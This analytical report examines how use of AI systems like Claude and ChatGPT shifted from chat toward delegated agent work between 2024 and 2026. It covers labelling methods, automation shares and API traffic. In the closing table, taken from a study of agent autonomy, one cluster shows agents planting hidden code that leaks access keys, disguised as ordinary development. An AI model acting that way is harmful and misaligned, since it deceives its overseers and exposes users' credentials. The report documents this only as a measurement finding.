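# From Conversation to Delegation: How the Use of AI Systems Has Changed Since 2024

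## What delegation means and how it is counted

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad ways. In collaboration, a person works with the system on a task, shaping the result through repeated exchanges. In delegation, the person hands the system a task to complete with little or no further input. Both were common in chat windows by late 2024. Companies now sell systems that can open files, run programs and send messages, and that may take dozens of steps before a person looks at anything. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in its Economic Index report of June 2026 that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks.

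How far this shift has gone matters to economists who want to know which jobs will change, and to anyone who worries about mistakes that nobody catches. It is hard to measure because the companies that sell the systems hold most of the records and mostly publish totals instead. The totals also depend heavily on the unit of counting, as an invented example shows.

### One task, done twice

A sales manager has a spreadsheet of last quarter's orders. Some rows appear twice, half the dates have the month first, and the north-west region is spelled three different ways. She needs a clean file and a half-page summary for a meeting.

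Suppose she uses a chat window. She pastes in thirty rows and asks what is wrong with them, and the model (the program that generates the replies) lists the faults. She asks for a formula to repair the dates, but the formula she gets produces an error in her spreadsheet, so she copies the error into the chat and the model corrects the formula. She deletes the duplicates and fixes the region names by hand. Then she works out the totals, pastes them into the chat and asks for a summary. The draft attributes a fall in the south to weak demand. She replies that the south lost one big client, and the model rewrites the paragraph.

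That makes ten messages, five from each side, and five turns. A turn is everything the system does between one human message and the moment it stops. A session is the connected series of turns on one piece of work. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

She could instead give the job to an agent, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. She writes one instruction, "Clean up the orders file in the shared folder and give me half a page on sales by region." The agent lists the folder, opens the file, writes a script and runs it. When the script fails on a date, the model receives the error, edits the script and runs it again. The agent then checks for leftover duplicates, adds up the totals, and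 saves a clean copy of the file and the summary.

A tool call is a request by the model to use an outside tool, so this session has ten tool calls and one turn. That number is typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of around ten actions per human prompt across about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The summary again gives weak demand in the south as the cause, because the file doesn't mention the lost client. Whether the error is corrected this time depends on how carefully the manager reads the half page.

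Either version could run on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before giving its final answer, and the tokens it generates while reasoning count as output. The second version could also run without the manager. Her firm could have a program send the same instruction every Monday at six through the API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. This would be a non-interactive run, in which a script, schedule or other program starts the work and no person takes part while it runs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups in which agents work continuously through a backlog or schedule and people step in only when something fails. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of its study of Claude Code sessions, but acknowledged that it makes up a substantial share of activity.

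### The five categories

The most widely used vocabulary for chat logs comes from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* began Anthropic's Economic Index. They sorted conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, into five patterns and grouped the patterns under two terms from labour economics. Automation means that technology substitutes for human labour, and augmentation means that technology complements it.

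| Category | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | States a task and takes the result, with minimal interaction | "Put these dates in one format." |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports what happened when she tried the result | "The formula gives an error. Now it gives a different one." |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the model's output over several exchanges | "Good, but shorten it and mention the lost client." |
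| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation rather than a finished product | "Why do spreadsheets mix up days and months?" |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the model check her own work | "Here are my regional totals. Do they add up?" |

Directive use comes closest to delegation. The automation share is broader because it also includes feedback loops. The augmentation share is a poor measure of collaboration because it includes learning, and a one-line question with a one-paragraph answer counts as learning even though it involves no back-and-forth.

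Each conversation gets one label. Handa and colleagues told the labelling model to choose the most frequent pattern, or "None" if it could not tell. In the ten-message chat, the manager relays an error, corrects the draft and makes some plain requests. A labeller could defend task iteration, feedback loop or directive, and either of the last two would classify the whole chat as automation.

### What counts as a feedback loop

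The original scheme counts feedback loops as automation, even though they can run to many messages. This makes sense because the person in them adds little judgement and mostly passes information between the computer and the model. The labelling prompt that Handa and colleagues published describes a human who is mainly "providing feedback from the environment", and the paper's example is a user who pastes in one programming error and then another. Nearly all the conversations in the category were about coding and debugging. In the agent version of the spreadsheet job, the model receives the error directly, without a person passing it on.

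Later descriptions of the feedback loop are looser. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that users in a feedback loop automate tasks and "provide feedback to Claude as needed", with no mention of the environment. Anthropic (2026) repeated that wording in its January report, *Economic primitives*. By June 2026, the company's example of a feedback loop was a user who asks for an edit to an email and then asks for it to be "more casual". Under the 2025 definitions, that is task iteration, a form of augmentation, because the user is refining the model's output.

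The published definition has therefore changed. It is less certain that the labels changed too, because the classifier uses its own prompt and the definition in a report is only a short description for readers. If the prompt changed in the same way, some conversations would have been reclassified from augmentation to automation without anyone behaving differently. The directive share avoids this problem, so it is the safer measure to follow over time.

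Researchers outside the company have not settled how to classify feedback loops either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) counts them as automation, ignores a "filtered" share that fits no category, and then labels each occupational task by whichever share is larger, automation or augmentation. One task in its tables is labeled augmentation on a split of 48.23% to 47.87%. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts feedback loops as augmentation, on the ground that people in them refine the output, and reports that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation and 21.3% automation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 points of the augmentation share. Counting them as automation, as Anthropic does, would raise the automation share to 53.8%, which would not support the paper's claim that AI use is overwhelmingly collaborative.

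### Four things that vary separately

People use "delegation", "autonomy" and "agentic" as near-synonyms, which conflates four quantities: how much a person hands over to the system, how long it runs, how many tools it uses, and how closely anyone watches it. These often change together, but any one of them can change without the others.

A person who delegates hands over a task and, to varying degrees, the decisions within it. Anthropic's January report describes "Translate this paragraph into French" as high in automation, because the user wants the whole task done, and low in autonomy, because the text leaves the model little to decide. In June the company rated autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest. Suppose the manager gives the agent specific rules: delete exact duplicates, put the day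 first, use these six region names. If she instead told it to clean the file as it saw fit, it could make the same ten tool calls over the same few minutes, with her watching just as little, but she would have left the model to decide what counts as a duplicate.

Running time can change while everything else stays the same. Anthropic offers a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output two and a half times as quickly, so the same instruction and the same tool calls take less time. Running time also doesn't measure difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, such figures describe how long a human would need. Readers sometimes mistake them for the length of time a model works alone.

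The number of tool calls depends a good deal on how the agent does the job. If the orders are in twelve files, one for each salesperson, the agent can open them one at a time or write one script that reads them all. Opening them one at a time takes about ten more calls, even though the manager delegates the same work and waits about as long either way.

Whether someone is watching an agent is the hardest part of delegation to detect from logs. If the manager never intervenes, the log will be the same whether she reads every step or goes to lunch. Logs do record interventions, but Anthropic needs two separate measures for Claude Code, how often people auto-approve and how often they interrupt. Auto-approving means letting the agent act without asking for confirmation of each action, and someone can do this every time while still watching and ready to stop it. Anthropic sees even less over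 the API, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work afterwards in their own system.

### How a model labels logs that nobody reads

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses a model to read and sort conversations. Sorting a million chats by hand would be slow and would require employees to read people's private conversations. The software records a set of attributes for each conversation. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the topic, it asks the model a question and stores the answer. It then converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar descriptions lie close together, groups nearby descriptions into clusters, and has the model write a title and summary for each cluster.

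Analysts see the clusters. The model is instructed to leave out private details, the software drops any cluster that draws on too few accounts or conversations, and a model finally removes any summaries that still contain private details. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the company can afford to repeat it. Assigning the five interaction categories takes only the question-and-answer step, in which the model reads a conversation alongside the five definitions, reasons for two or three sentences and returns a label.

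The evidence that the labels are accurate is stronger for topics than for interaction categories. Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial chats with known topics, and Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy. For the interaction categories, Handa and colleagues had people check 150 conversations, and the checkers agreed with the model's label in 90.7% of them. A sample that small leaves a margin of error of about five points either way. The conversations also came from users who had sent in feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets staff read such chats, and Handa and colleagues concede that these probably differ from ordinary ones.

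The choice of labelling model also affects the results. Appel and colleagues found an automation share of 49% when one version of Claude labelled their August 2025 conversations. The share was 45% when an older version labelled the same conversations. Errors can also mostly go in one direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements about human involvement in tool calls, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

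Coding agents allow a better test, because the software automatically records what happened. Anthropic reports that more than 90% of the sessions the classifier marked as creating or modifying code did show changed lines of code. There is no such record of whether a person was learning something or refining a draft. The labels also reflect only what happens inside the chat window. If the manager gets a summary with one instruction and then rewrites half of it in her word processor, the conversation is still labeled directive. For this reason, Handa and colleagues suspected that the true share of augmentation was higher than they had measured.

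### Conversations, tokens, tool calls, hours

Suppose ten managers do the spreadsheet job in one week, nine by chat and one with the agent. The quantities below are invented but plausible.

| Unit | Each chat | The agent run | Agent's share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Human messages | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| Tokens | 5,000 | 90,000 | 67% |
| Tool calls | 0 | 10 | 100% |
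| System's running time | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 40% |
| Person's time | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 1% |

The same week of records could support the claim that the managers delegated 10% of the work, two thirds of it, or all of it.

Counting conversations gives a quick question the same weight as an agent run that lasts an afternoon. This method suits questions about what people choose to use the system for. Token counts track computation, and agents use many tokens, largely because the model rereads the accumulated material at each step. Token use also depends on the kind of output. In the work-related conversations that Anthropic examined for its June report, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median, so one app outweighs fifteen explanations in a token count. But a large token count doesn't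 prove that the person was less involved. Conversations that matched the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those that matched the worst-paid third, but they also had about one and a half times as many turns.

Counting tool calls gives more weight to work that comes in many small steps. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled close to a million individual tool calls from its API, and it warns that this over-represents software projects with repeated file edits. A translation delegated whole in a chat window may involve no tool calls, so such a sample would miss it. Counting hours could mean counting the machine's running time or the person's time. The machine's running time falls when models get faster or when several agents share a job, and the person's time falls as she delegates more.

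Even "conversation" means different things in different data sources. On Claude.ai, a conversation is the whole exchange. API requests contain nothing that links them, so each of Anthropic's API records is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. If the manager's agent made its calls one after another through the API, its run would appear as eleven unrelated records, one for each tool call and one for the closing report. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's study of Claude Code telemetry, can separate turns because its data include the human input. It uses turn length to look for highly autonomous agents, then combines turns into sessions to study supervision, because its productivity data line up better with whole sessions.

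## Delegation in chat logs, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has sorted samples of Claude.ai conversations into the five categories since the winter of 2024–25, and its Economic Index now has five readings. Directive use rose 12 percentage points between the first reading and August 2025. It then fell 7 points by November and barely changed over the following three months.

| Report | Sample dates | Claude.ai chats | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | Automation, unclassified chats left out |
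|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | over 4 million in the whole study | 27% | 41% | 56% | 43% |
| Mar 2025 | Feb–Mar 2025 | 1 million | – | – | – | 43% |
| Sep 2025 | Aug 2025 | 1 million | 39% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Jan 2026 | 13–20 Nov 2025 | 1 million | 32% | 45% | 52% | 46% |
| Mar 2026 | 5–12 Feb 2026 | 1 million | about 33% | 44% | 53% | 45% |

The last column is there because people quote these figures on two scales. Handa and colleagues reported the opening split as 43% automation and 57% augmentation. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues reported 41% and 56% for the same period, including in the total the few percent of conversations that fit none of the five categories. Comparing the original 43% with November's 45% mixes the two scales and makes the rise look about half as large as it was. For March 2025, Anthropic described the split as almost unchanged,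 with augmentation still at 57%, a figure on the first scale.

In the February 2026 row, the 53% for augmentation comes from PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, and the 44% for automation comes from third-party notes on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The same notes give a directive share of 38.1% for people who had signed up within the past six months and 29.4% for everyone else. The newer group seems to have produced about half of the chats, since the overall figures for work use and for the reading level of prompts fall roughly midway between the two groups. That implies an overall directive share of about 33%, and any plausible mix of the two groups gives a result within a point or two of that estimate.

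Subtracting the directive share from the automation share gives the share of feedback loops, in which people mostly pass errors back to the model. It fell from 14% of chats to 10% in August 2025, then recovered to 13% in November. The decline to August offset about a third of the jump in directive use. This fits the changes in coding use that Appel and colleagues found. By August, tasks that create new code had grown from 4.1% to 8.6% of use, while debugging had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. A programmer who gets working code at the first attempt has no errors to paste back. She delegates only a little more than before, because pasting errors back took little judgement.

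Random sampling error is too small to explain the peak. With a million chats, the error on a share near 45% is about 0.1 percentage points. Other causes are possible, including one unrelated to how people behave.

### The model that does the labelling

Anthropic labelled the March 2025 sample with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the August sample with Sonnet 4 and the November sample with Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 3.7 as the labeller, the August automation share is 45% instead of 49%, so the rise since the first reading is four points instead of eight. Appel and colleagues still found a significant increase in directive use.

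No comparable check has been published for the fall in the automation share between August and November. Appel and colleagues mentioned the switch to Sonnet 4.5 in a footnote and described the differences between labelling models as modest. A four-point effect is modest if the question is whether most API traffic is automated, but it matters more here because the automation share also fell by exactly four points. The share is 45% both in the August sample as labelled by Sonnet 3.7 and in the November sample as labelled by Sonnet 4.5.

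Sonnet 4 may have applied the directive label more freely than the models before and after it. If so, automation rose by a few points between early 2025 and August and has been close to flat since, with no real spike. The main evidence against this is that directive use fell by 7 points, more than the one labelling effect Anthropic has measured. But Anthropic measured that effect for automation as a whole, and the effect on the directive label alone could be larger. Labelling the same chats with both models would settle the question. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio, a full run over a million conversations would cost about $490.

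The timing of the samples is a smaller concern. Each sample appears to cover a short period, and the last two cover a single week each, so school holidays can affect the results. Coursework fell from 19% of chats in November to 12% in February, with a drop of 12 points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points elsewhere. Education and library tasks made up 12.7% of use in August, up from 11.0% in March, so the August sample does not appear to have been short of students, even though August is a holiday month in much of the world. Fewer students asking for explanations would have raised the automation share.

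### New users

Appel and colleagues acknowledged that a changing user base might explain the August jump, but it can account for only a small part of the increase. In February 2026, newer users were 8.7 points more likely than long-standing ones to write directive chats. If the gap was similar in 2025, replacing every experienced user with a newcomer would have raised the directive share by less than 9 points, and the actual rise was 12. A more realistic change, such as newcomers going from half of users to three quarters, would have added about 2 points.

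The automation share fell by one percentage point after November, although new users, who delegate more, should have pushed it up. Sign-ups increased around February 2026, when Anthropic was advertising at the Super Bowl, and Anthropic describes the people who joined as more casual users. Some other factor must have offset their effect that winter.

The small gain in augmentation may partly reflect the questions casual users ask. It came from the learning and validation categories, and Anthropic noticed more simple factual queries in February, such as those about sports results and the weather. A request for last night's score probably counts as learning, and so as augmentation. A falling automation share is therefore weak evidence that people have started to work more closely with the model.

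### Better models and new features

Better models are the most natural explanation for the rise in directive use to August 2025. When a model's first attempt is more usable, people need fewer corrections and more of their chats end after one instruction. Appel and colleagues checked whether a change in the mix of tasks explained the rise and found more directive use across a wide range of occupational categories, as one would expect if the models had improved.

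The directive share didn't keep rising, even though the models kept improving. Anthropic took its November sample just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and its February sample about three months later, around the release of Opus 4.6. Between the two samples, the share of automated chats fell from 45% to 44%.

The measures of difficulty give little support to one defence of the capability explanation, that people bring harder problems to a better model and these take more discussion. Claude's estimate of how long the average task would take a person working alone fell slightly, from 185.5 to 183.8 minutes, and the schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. A second defence, that the work easiest to delegate had moved out of chat entirely, is harder to dismiss.

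Appel and colleagues also considered that people might learn to delegate with practice. Anthropic later found that experienced users write fewer directive chats, which counts against this idea, but it compared different people rather than following the same ones over time.

The effect of new features is harder to test because they could have raised or lowered the directive share. Anthropic added web search to Claude.ai in March 2025 and a Research mode in April. By August, two kinds of task that use these features, searching electronic sources and internet-based research, had grown many times over but together still made up less than 1% of use. These tasks can't have caused the 12-point change in the directive share on their own.

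Appel and colleagues suggest that file creation, persistent memory and Skills (a way to customise Claude for particular workflows) may have made use more collaborative in the autumn. The timing fits, and most of the growth in augmentation came from people refining a piece of work over several exchanges. But the same features could just as easily have explained a fall in collaboration. If the sales manager can download a finished spreadsheet, she may need one message where she used to need five. If Claude remembers her six region names, she can leave them out of the next request. Without a comparison between people who had the features and people who did not, the explanation is based only on timing.

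### Coding work leaving the chat window

When people move work from chat to another product, the automated share of chats can fall while delegation rises. In an invented example, people hold 100 chats, 40 about coding and 60 about other things. Automation accounts for 60% of the coding chats (24) and 35% of the rest (21), so the automation share is 45%. Then 30 of the coding chats move to an agent, where 79% of the work counts as automation.

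| | Pieces of work | Automated | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, all in chat | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| After, chat window | 70 | 27 | 38.6% |
| After, agent | 30 | 23.7 | 79% |
| After, both products | 100 | 50.7 | 50.7% |

Ten coding chats, six of them automated, remain in the chat window, along with all 60 non-coding chats. An analyst who saw only the chat logs would report that delegation fell by more than 6 points, when it actually rose by almost 6.

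Moving coding work from chat to agents is enough to lower the automated share of chats, because the chats that leave are more automated than the ones that stay. The move alone does not raise the combined share, which would have stayed at 45% if people had automated the moved work at the old rate of 60%. The entire 5.7-point rise comes from people handing over more of the same coding work once they have an agent.

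The combined figure also assumes that each agent session replaces one chat. If people finish in 10 agent sessions what used to take them 30 chats, 34.9 of the 80 total pieces of work are automated, or 43.6%. That is lower than the 45% at the start, even though people are delegating more of their coding.

Coding has declined as a share of Claude.ai conversations, with computer and mathematical tasks falling from a peak of 40% in March 2025 to 37% in August and 34% in November. This decline is too small to explain the autumn fall in the automation share by itself. At the rates in the example, a drop in coding from 37% to 34% of conversations lowers the automation share by about three quarters of a percentage point, but the measured fall was four points. Coding would have had to shrink by 16 points to produce the whole fall.

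The effect would be larger if people moved their most delegable coding first and kept the conversational part in the chat window, because the automation rate among the remaining coding chats would also drop. That is plausible, but Appel and colleagues describe the return to augmentation as broad, with changes across occupational groups, and coding agents can't explain why people drafting lesson plans or business letters became less directive. Anthropic also describes the coding that moved as "augmentative usage in Claude.ai" that became more automated elsewhere. If the departing chats were less automated than average, their departure would have raised the automation rate among the remaining chats, whereas in the example it falls.

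It is unclear how much coding had left Claude.ai by February 2026. Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, but also that their share had fallen by 18% since August. An 18% fall from 37% would leave about 30%. Anthropic switched to a newer edition of the US government's occupational codes between reports, which may explain some of the discrepancy. If the share was 30%, then at the example's rates the loss of coding would explain less than 2 points of the 5-point fall in automation between August and February.

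Work other than coding may also move from chat to agents. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, which gives people who don't write software some of the file-handling abilities of its coding agent. Anthropic's June report (Anthropic, 2026) combined chat with Cowork for most of its analysis and replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling. A future automation share calculated this way would include some of the delegation that the chat logs miss, but it would not be directly comparable with the figures in the column above, because part of any increase would come from adding a product in which people delegate more.

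My reading of the candidates can be put in order of weight.

The change of labelling model ranks first among the causes because no other cause has a measured effect as large as the autumn fall. The move of coding out of chat ranks second. Better models probably explain the rest of the rise to August, after the labelling effect is removed.

### Asking, doing and expressing on ChatGPT

OpenAI's logs cover far more people, and researchers classified them under a different scheme. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages from consumer accounts into asking, doing and expressing. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each and had a model label it. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, calls the study the largest of consumer ChatGPT use to that date.

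In "asking" messages, users want information or advice to help them understand something or make a decision. In "doing" messages, they instruct ChatGPT to perform a task. "Expressing" covers messages that fit neither category, such as a greeting or a remark about the user's day.

Doing is a looser measure of delegation than directive use because it describes one message, not the whole exchange. In the sales manager's chat about her spreadsheet, her question about what was wrong with the rows counts as asking, while her request for a formula, the error she sent back and her request for a summary could all count as doing. Three of her five messages could therefore be doing, even though she shaped the result throughout. When she gives the whole job to an agent, she writes only one doing message, so a person can delegate more while sending fewer doing messages.

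Over the whole sample, Chatterji and co-authors classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. In July 2024, asking and doing each made up roughly 46% of messages, and expressing made up 8%. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%. Doing was more common in work messages, at about 56%.

Some of the decline reflects a shift toward use outside work, where people ask more and instruct less. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all ChatGPT messages within a year. If the share of doing messages had stayed constant both at work and outside it, this shift would have lowered the overall share by 3 or 4 points. The measured fall was about 11 points, so most of it must have come from changes within work use, within non-work use, or both.

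### The 2026 figures

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a longer data series covering July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers the part about jobs, which includes 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI samples a million messages a month from adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 study.

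Country figures suggest that doing has held steady at work. In India, it made up about half of work use in both July 2024 and September 2026, according to Khandelwal's *How do Indians use ChatGPT?* (2026). Over those two years, asking fell and expressing rose, both at work and outside it. In Spain, doing makes up almost half of work use and asking about half of private use, according to Xataka's *Creíamos que la IA iba a escribir por nosotros* (2026). Neither country's figures show that people at work have moved from asking questions to handing over tasks, though two countries can't represent the whole world.

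The rise in expressing is hard to interpret because some of it could be small talk and some could be people supplying context, which is a form of collaboration. For example, the sales manager's most useful contribution to the summary is her message that the south lost one big client, but a strict labeller might call it expressing because she neither asks for information nor gives an instruction.

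The topics people raise have changed more clearly. According to Search Engine Journal, writing made up 34.1% of messages in July 2024 but only 21.4% by September 2026, while information seeking grew from 16.7% to 20.2%. Many writing requests ask for a finished or edited text, so their decline fits a falling share of "doing" messages. Most of the change seems to have happened outside work. Information seeking stayed between 10.7% and 12.1% of work messages every month until July 2026, then rose to 15.2% in September.

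The new series also casts some doubt on the old one. Chatterji and co-authors reported that information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in the year from July 2024. In the new data it grew from 16.7% to 18.3% over the same months, a rise of less than 2 points rather than 10. The two series are closer on writing, which fell by 12 points in the old one and 8.4 in the new one.

Search Engine Journal suggests that the two series differ because of sampling. Taking one message from each conversation gives a single question the same weight as a thirty-message discussion, whereas sampling from all messages gives the discussion thirty times the weight. If people had many more short question-and-answer chats that year, the first method would show a much steeper rise in information seeking. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. The 11-point fall in doing rests on the same one-message-per-conversation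 sample, so its size is best treated as uncertain until someone reconciles the two series.

Neither ChatGPT series contradicts the rise in directive use on Claude.ai up to August 2025, because the two companies count different units and their users want different things. Computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, while coding help has fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). OpenAI's figures also leave out Enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so the 4.6% alone doesn't show how many programmers have stopped asking OpenAI's models for code and how many now ask through Codex.

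## Delegation in API traffic

Much of the coding that left Claude.ai reappears in Anthropic's API traffic, the requests that software sends to the model. Anthropic (2026) describes this traffic as mostly business use. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of it as automation in August 2025, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. Companies may well delegate more than individuals do, but the five categories were designed for people and would produce a similar gap for requests that programs write, regardless of how much the companies rely on the results.

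### When the user is a program

Suppose the sales manager's firm gets complaints by email. A program sends each email to the model with a fixed instruction ("Sort this into billing, delivery or damage, and draft a reply"). The model returns a category and a draft, which the program files. The exchange contains one task and one result, so a labeller classifies it as directive.

A program's requests can hardly be classified as anything but automation, because the augmentation categories all require a person who is learning, checking or refining something. Even if the program sent every draft over 200 words back to the model, the resulting feedback loop would count as automation.

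The API share is still well below 100%, probably because many companies use the API to build products for people. A tutoring app sends a pupil's question and the earlier conversation, which a labeller can recognise as learning. Claude Code also sends its requests through the API, and a person types the prompts in most of its sessions. The API figure therefore includes both programs that run unattended and products that people use directly.

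An automation label describes the form of the exchange but doesn't show what happens to the result. One firm might send every drafted reply straight to the customer, while another might have a clerk read each draft, rewrite a third of them and discard a few. Both firms would send identical requests, and Anthropic can't see the email system where the clerk does her work.

API traffic doesn't show whether a person checks the output, which weakens some inferences about jobs. Appel and colleagues found that office and administrative tasks grew by 3 percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API traffic. Because most API use is automated, they suggested that businesses were increasingly automating routine work such as email management and document processing. They measured the growth, but their suggestion applies the average automation rate of all API traffic to one kind of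 task, and a clerk might check a drafted email before it goes out. In March 2026, Anthropic made a more cautious claim about customer service representatives, that jobs with many tasks in automated workflows are more likely to change. That claim holds whether or not a clerk still checks the output, since the job can change without being eliminated.

A program can also give the model only information that someone has recorded. Appel and colleagues argue that the need to supply the right context limits how far companies can use models for complex work, and that some would have to modernise their data first. The manager knew that the south had lost one big client. A program that sends the orders file every Monday would have to get that information from a customer database, if anyone had entered it. Price seems to be less of an obstacle. The most common tasks in the API data tend to cost more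 than rarer ones, which suggests that companies choose tasks by what the model can do and what the result is worth.

### The automation share since 2025

Anthropic has published three readings of API automation, the last of them without a number in the main text.

| Report | Sample | Automation share of API traffic | Computer and mathematical tasks | Ten most common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Aug 2025 | 77% | 44% | 28% |
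| Jan 2026 | Nov 2025 | about three quarters | 46% | 32% |
| Mar 2026 | Feb 2026 | "decreased sharply" | about 50% | 33% |

The 50% figure is an estimate. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) gave only the 14% growth since August, which would raise a share of 44% to about 50%.

Anthropic reported a sharp decrease in automation, but wrote in the introduction to the same report that augmentation had "increased slightly" in API traffic. Every record counts as automation, augmentation or neither, so both statements can be true only if most of the decrease in automation was matched by an increase in records that fit neither category. With invented numbers, both descriptions would fit if automation fell from 75% to 60%, augmentation rose from 22% to 25%, and unclassified records rose from 3% to 15%.

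Claude Code is a plausible explanation. By February it made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits coding work into small requests that the classifier treats as separate tasks. A request from the middle of a debugging job contains some test output and the model's next step. The classifier might label this a feedback loop, because an error has gone back to the model, or directive, because nobody has intervened. It might also return "None".

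PPC Land likewise attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, but gives no evidence. The main alternative explanation is that Claude Code brought more people into API traffic, and that they correct and refine the model's work as they do in chat. That would have raised augmentation by about as much as automation fell. A new labelling model could also have contributed, since a change of model moved the Claude.ai share by four points in August.

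Anthropic doesn't treat the fall as a retreat from delegation. In the same March report, it says coding is moving from chat to "more automated workflows" in the API, where workflows are far more likely to be directive. But it shows the fall only in an appendix chart and doesn't discuss it in the text, which makes this interpretation harder to judge.

Later data does not resolve this question. Anthropic began releasing monthly API data with its June 2026 report, but the report's main text contains no automation share for the API. The automation share in its survey chapter comes from respondents' own sessions in Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. In mid-November 2026, the Anthropic index page still listed 26 June as its last update.

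### A larger share or more traffic

The automated share of API traffic was roughly flat in the autumn of 2025 and lower by February 2026, so a rising share can't be driving delegation through the API, though the amount of traffic could be. The Economic Index can't measure that amount directly, because Anthropic samples a million records regardless of total traffic.

Growth in API traffic can raise the overall share of delegated use even when the published share for each product stays the same. For example, if a company's chat product is 45% automated, its API is 75% automated, and the two handle equal numbers of requests, 60% of all requests are automated. If API traffic then triples while chat traffic stays the same, the overall share rises to 67.5%.

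The evidence that traffic is growing is indirect but fairly consistent. Anthropic reports that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. It also reports that two kinds of unattended work at least doubled their share of API traffic in the three months to February. These were sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, and market trading, including programs that monitor positions and propose investments. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Few other firms are likely to be close to that ratio.

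Request counts exaggerate the growth in delegation. An agent run produces many API records, whereas a chat was one conversation, so traffic would multiply even if people delegated the same jobs as before.

In *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that the average organisation among its business customers used about 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier. The starting point was very low, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024. A few large customers that build reasoning models into their own products can also raise the average considerably. Even an increase at a typical customer wouldn't show that people were less involved, because a model may reason at length while someone waits for the answer.

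OpenAI also reported that weekly users of Projects and Custom GPTs grew about 19-fold during 2025, and that about a fifth of ChatGPT Enterprise messages went through them. It treats both as structured workflows. A Project keeps the files and chats for one piece of work together, and a Custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with saved instructions. The sales manager could store her six region names and preferred layout in one, so colleagues who used it wouldn't have to explain them, but they would still type each request and read each reply. The growth is good evidence that companies are standardising their use of ChatGPT, but only weak evidence that they are delegating more work to it. Total Enterprise messages grew about eightfold over roughly the same year, so some of the increase reflects growth in overall use.

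### What agents do through the API

Automation shares don't show whether a program only drafts replies or also sends them. Anthropic looked at actions more directly in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covers Claude Code and the public API. For the API, it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026.

For each call, Claude read the context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It then scored the action's risk from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm). It also scored the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. The software grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

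| What the agents in the cluster appear to do | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hidden code that leaks access keys, disguised as ordinary development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
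| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Check whether a system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

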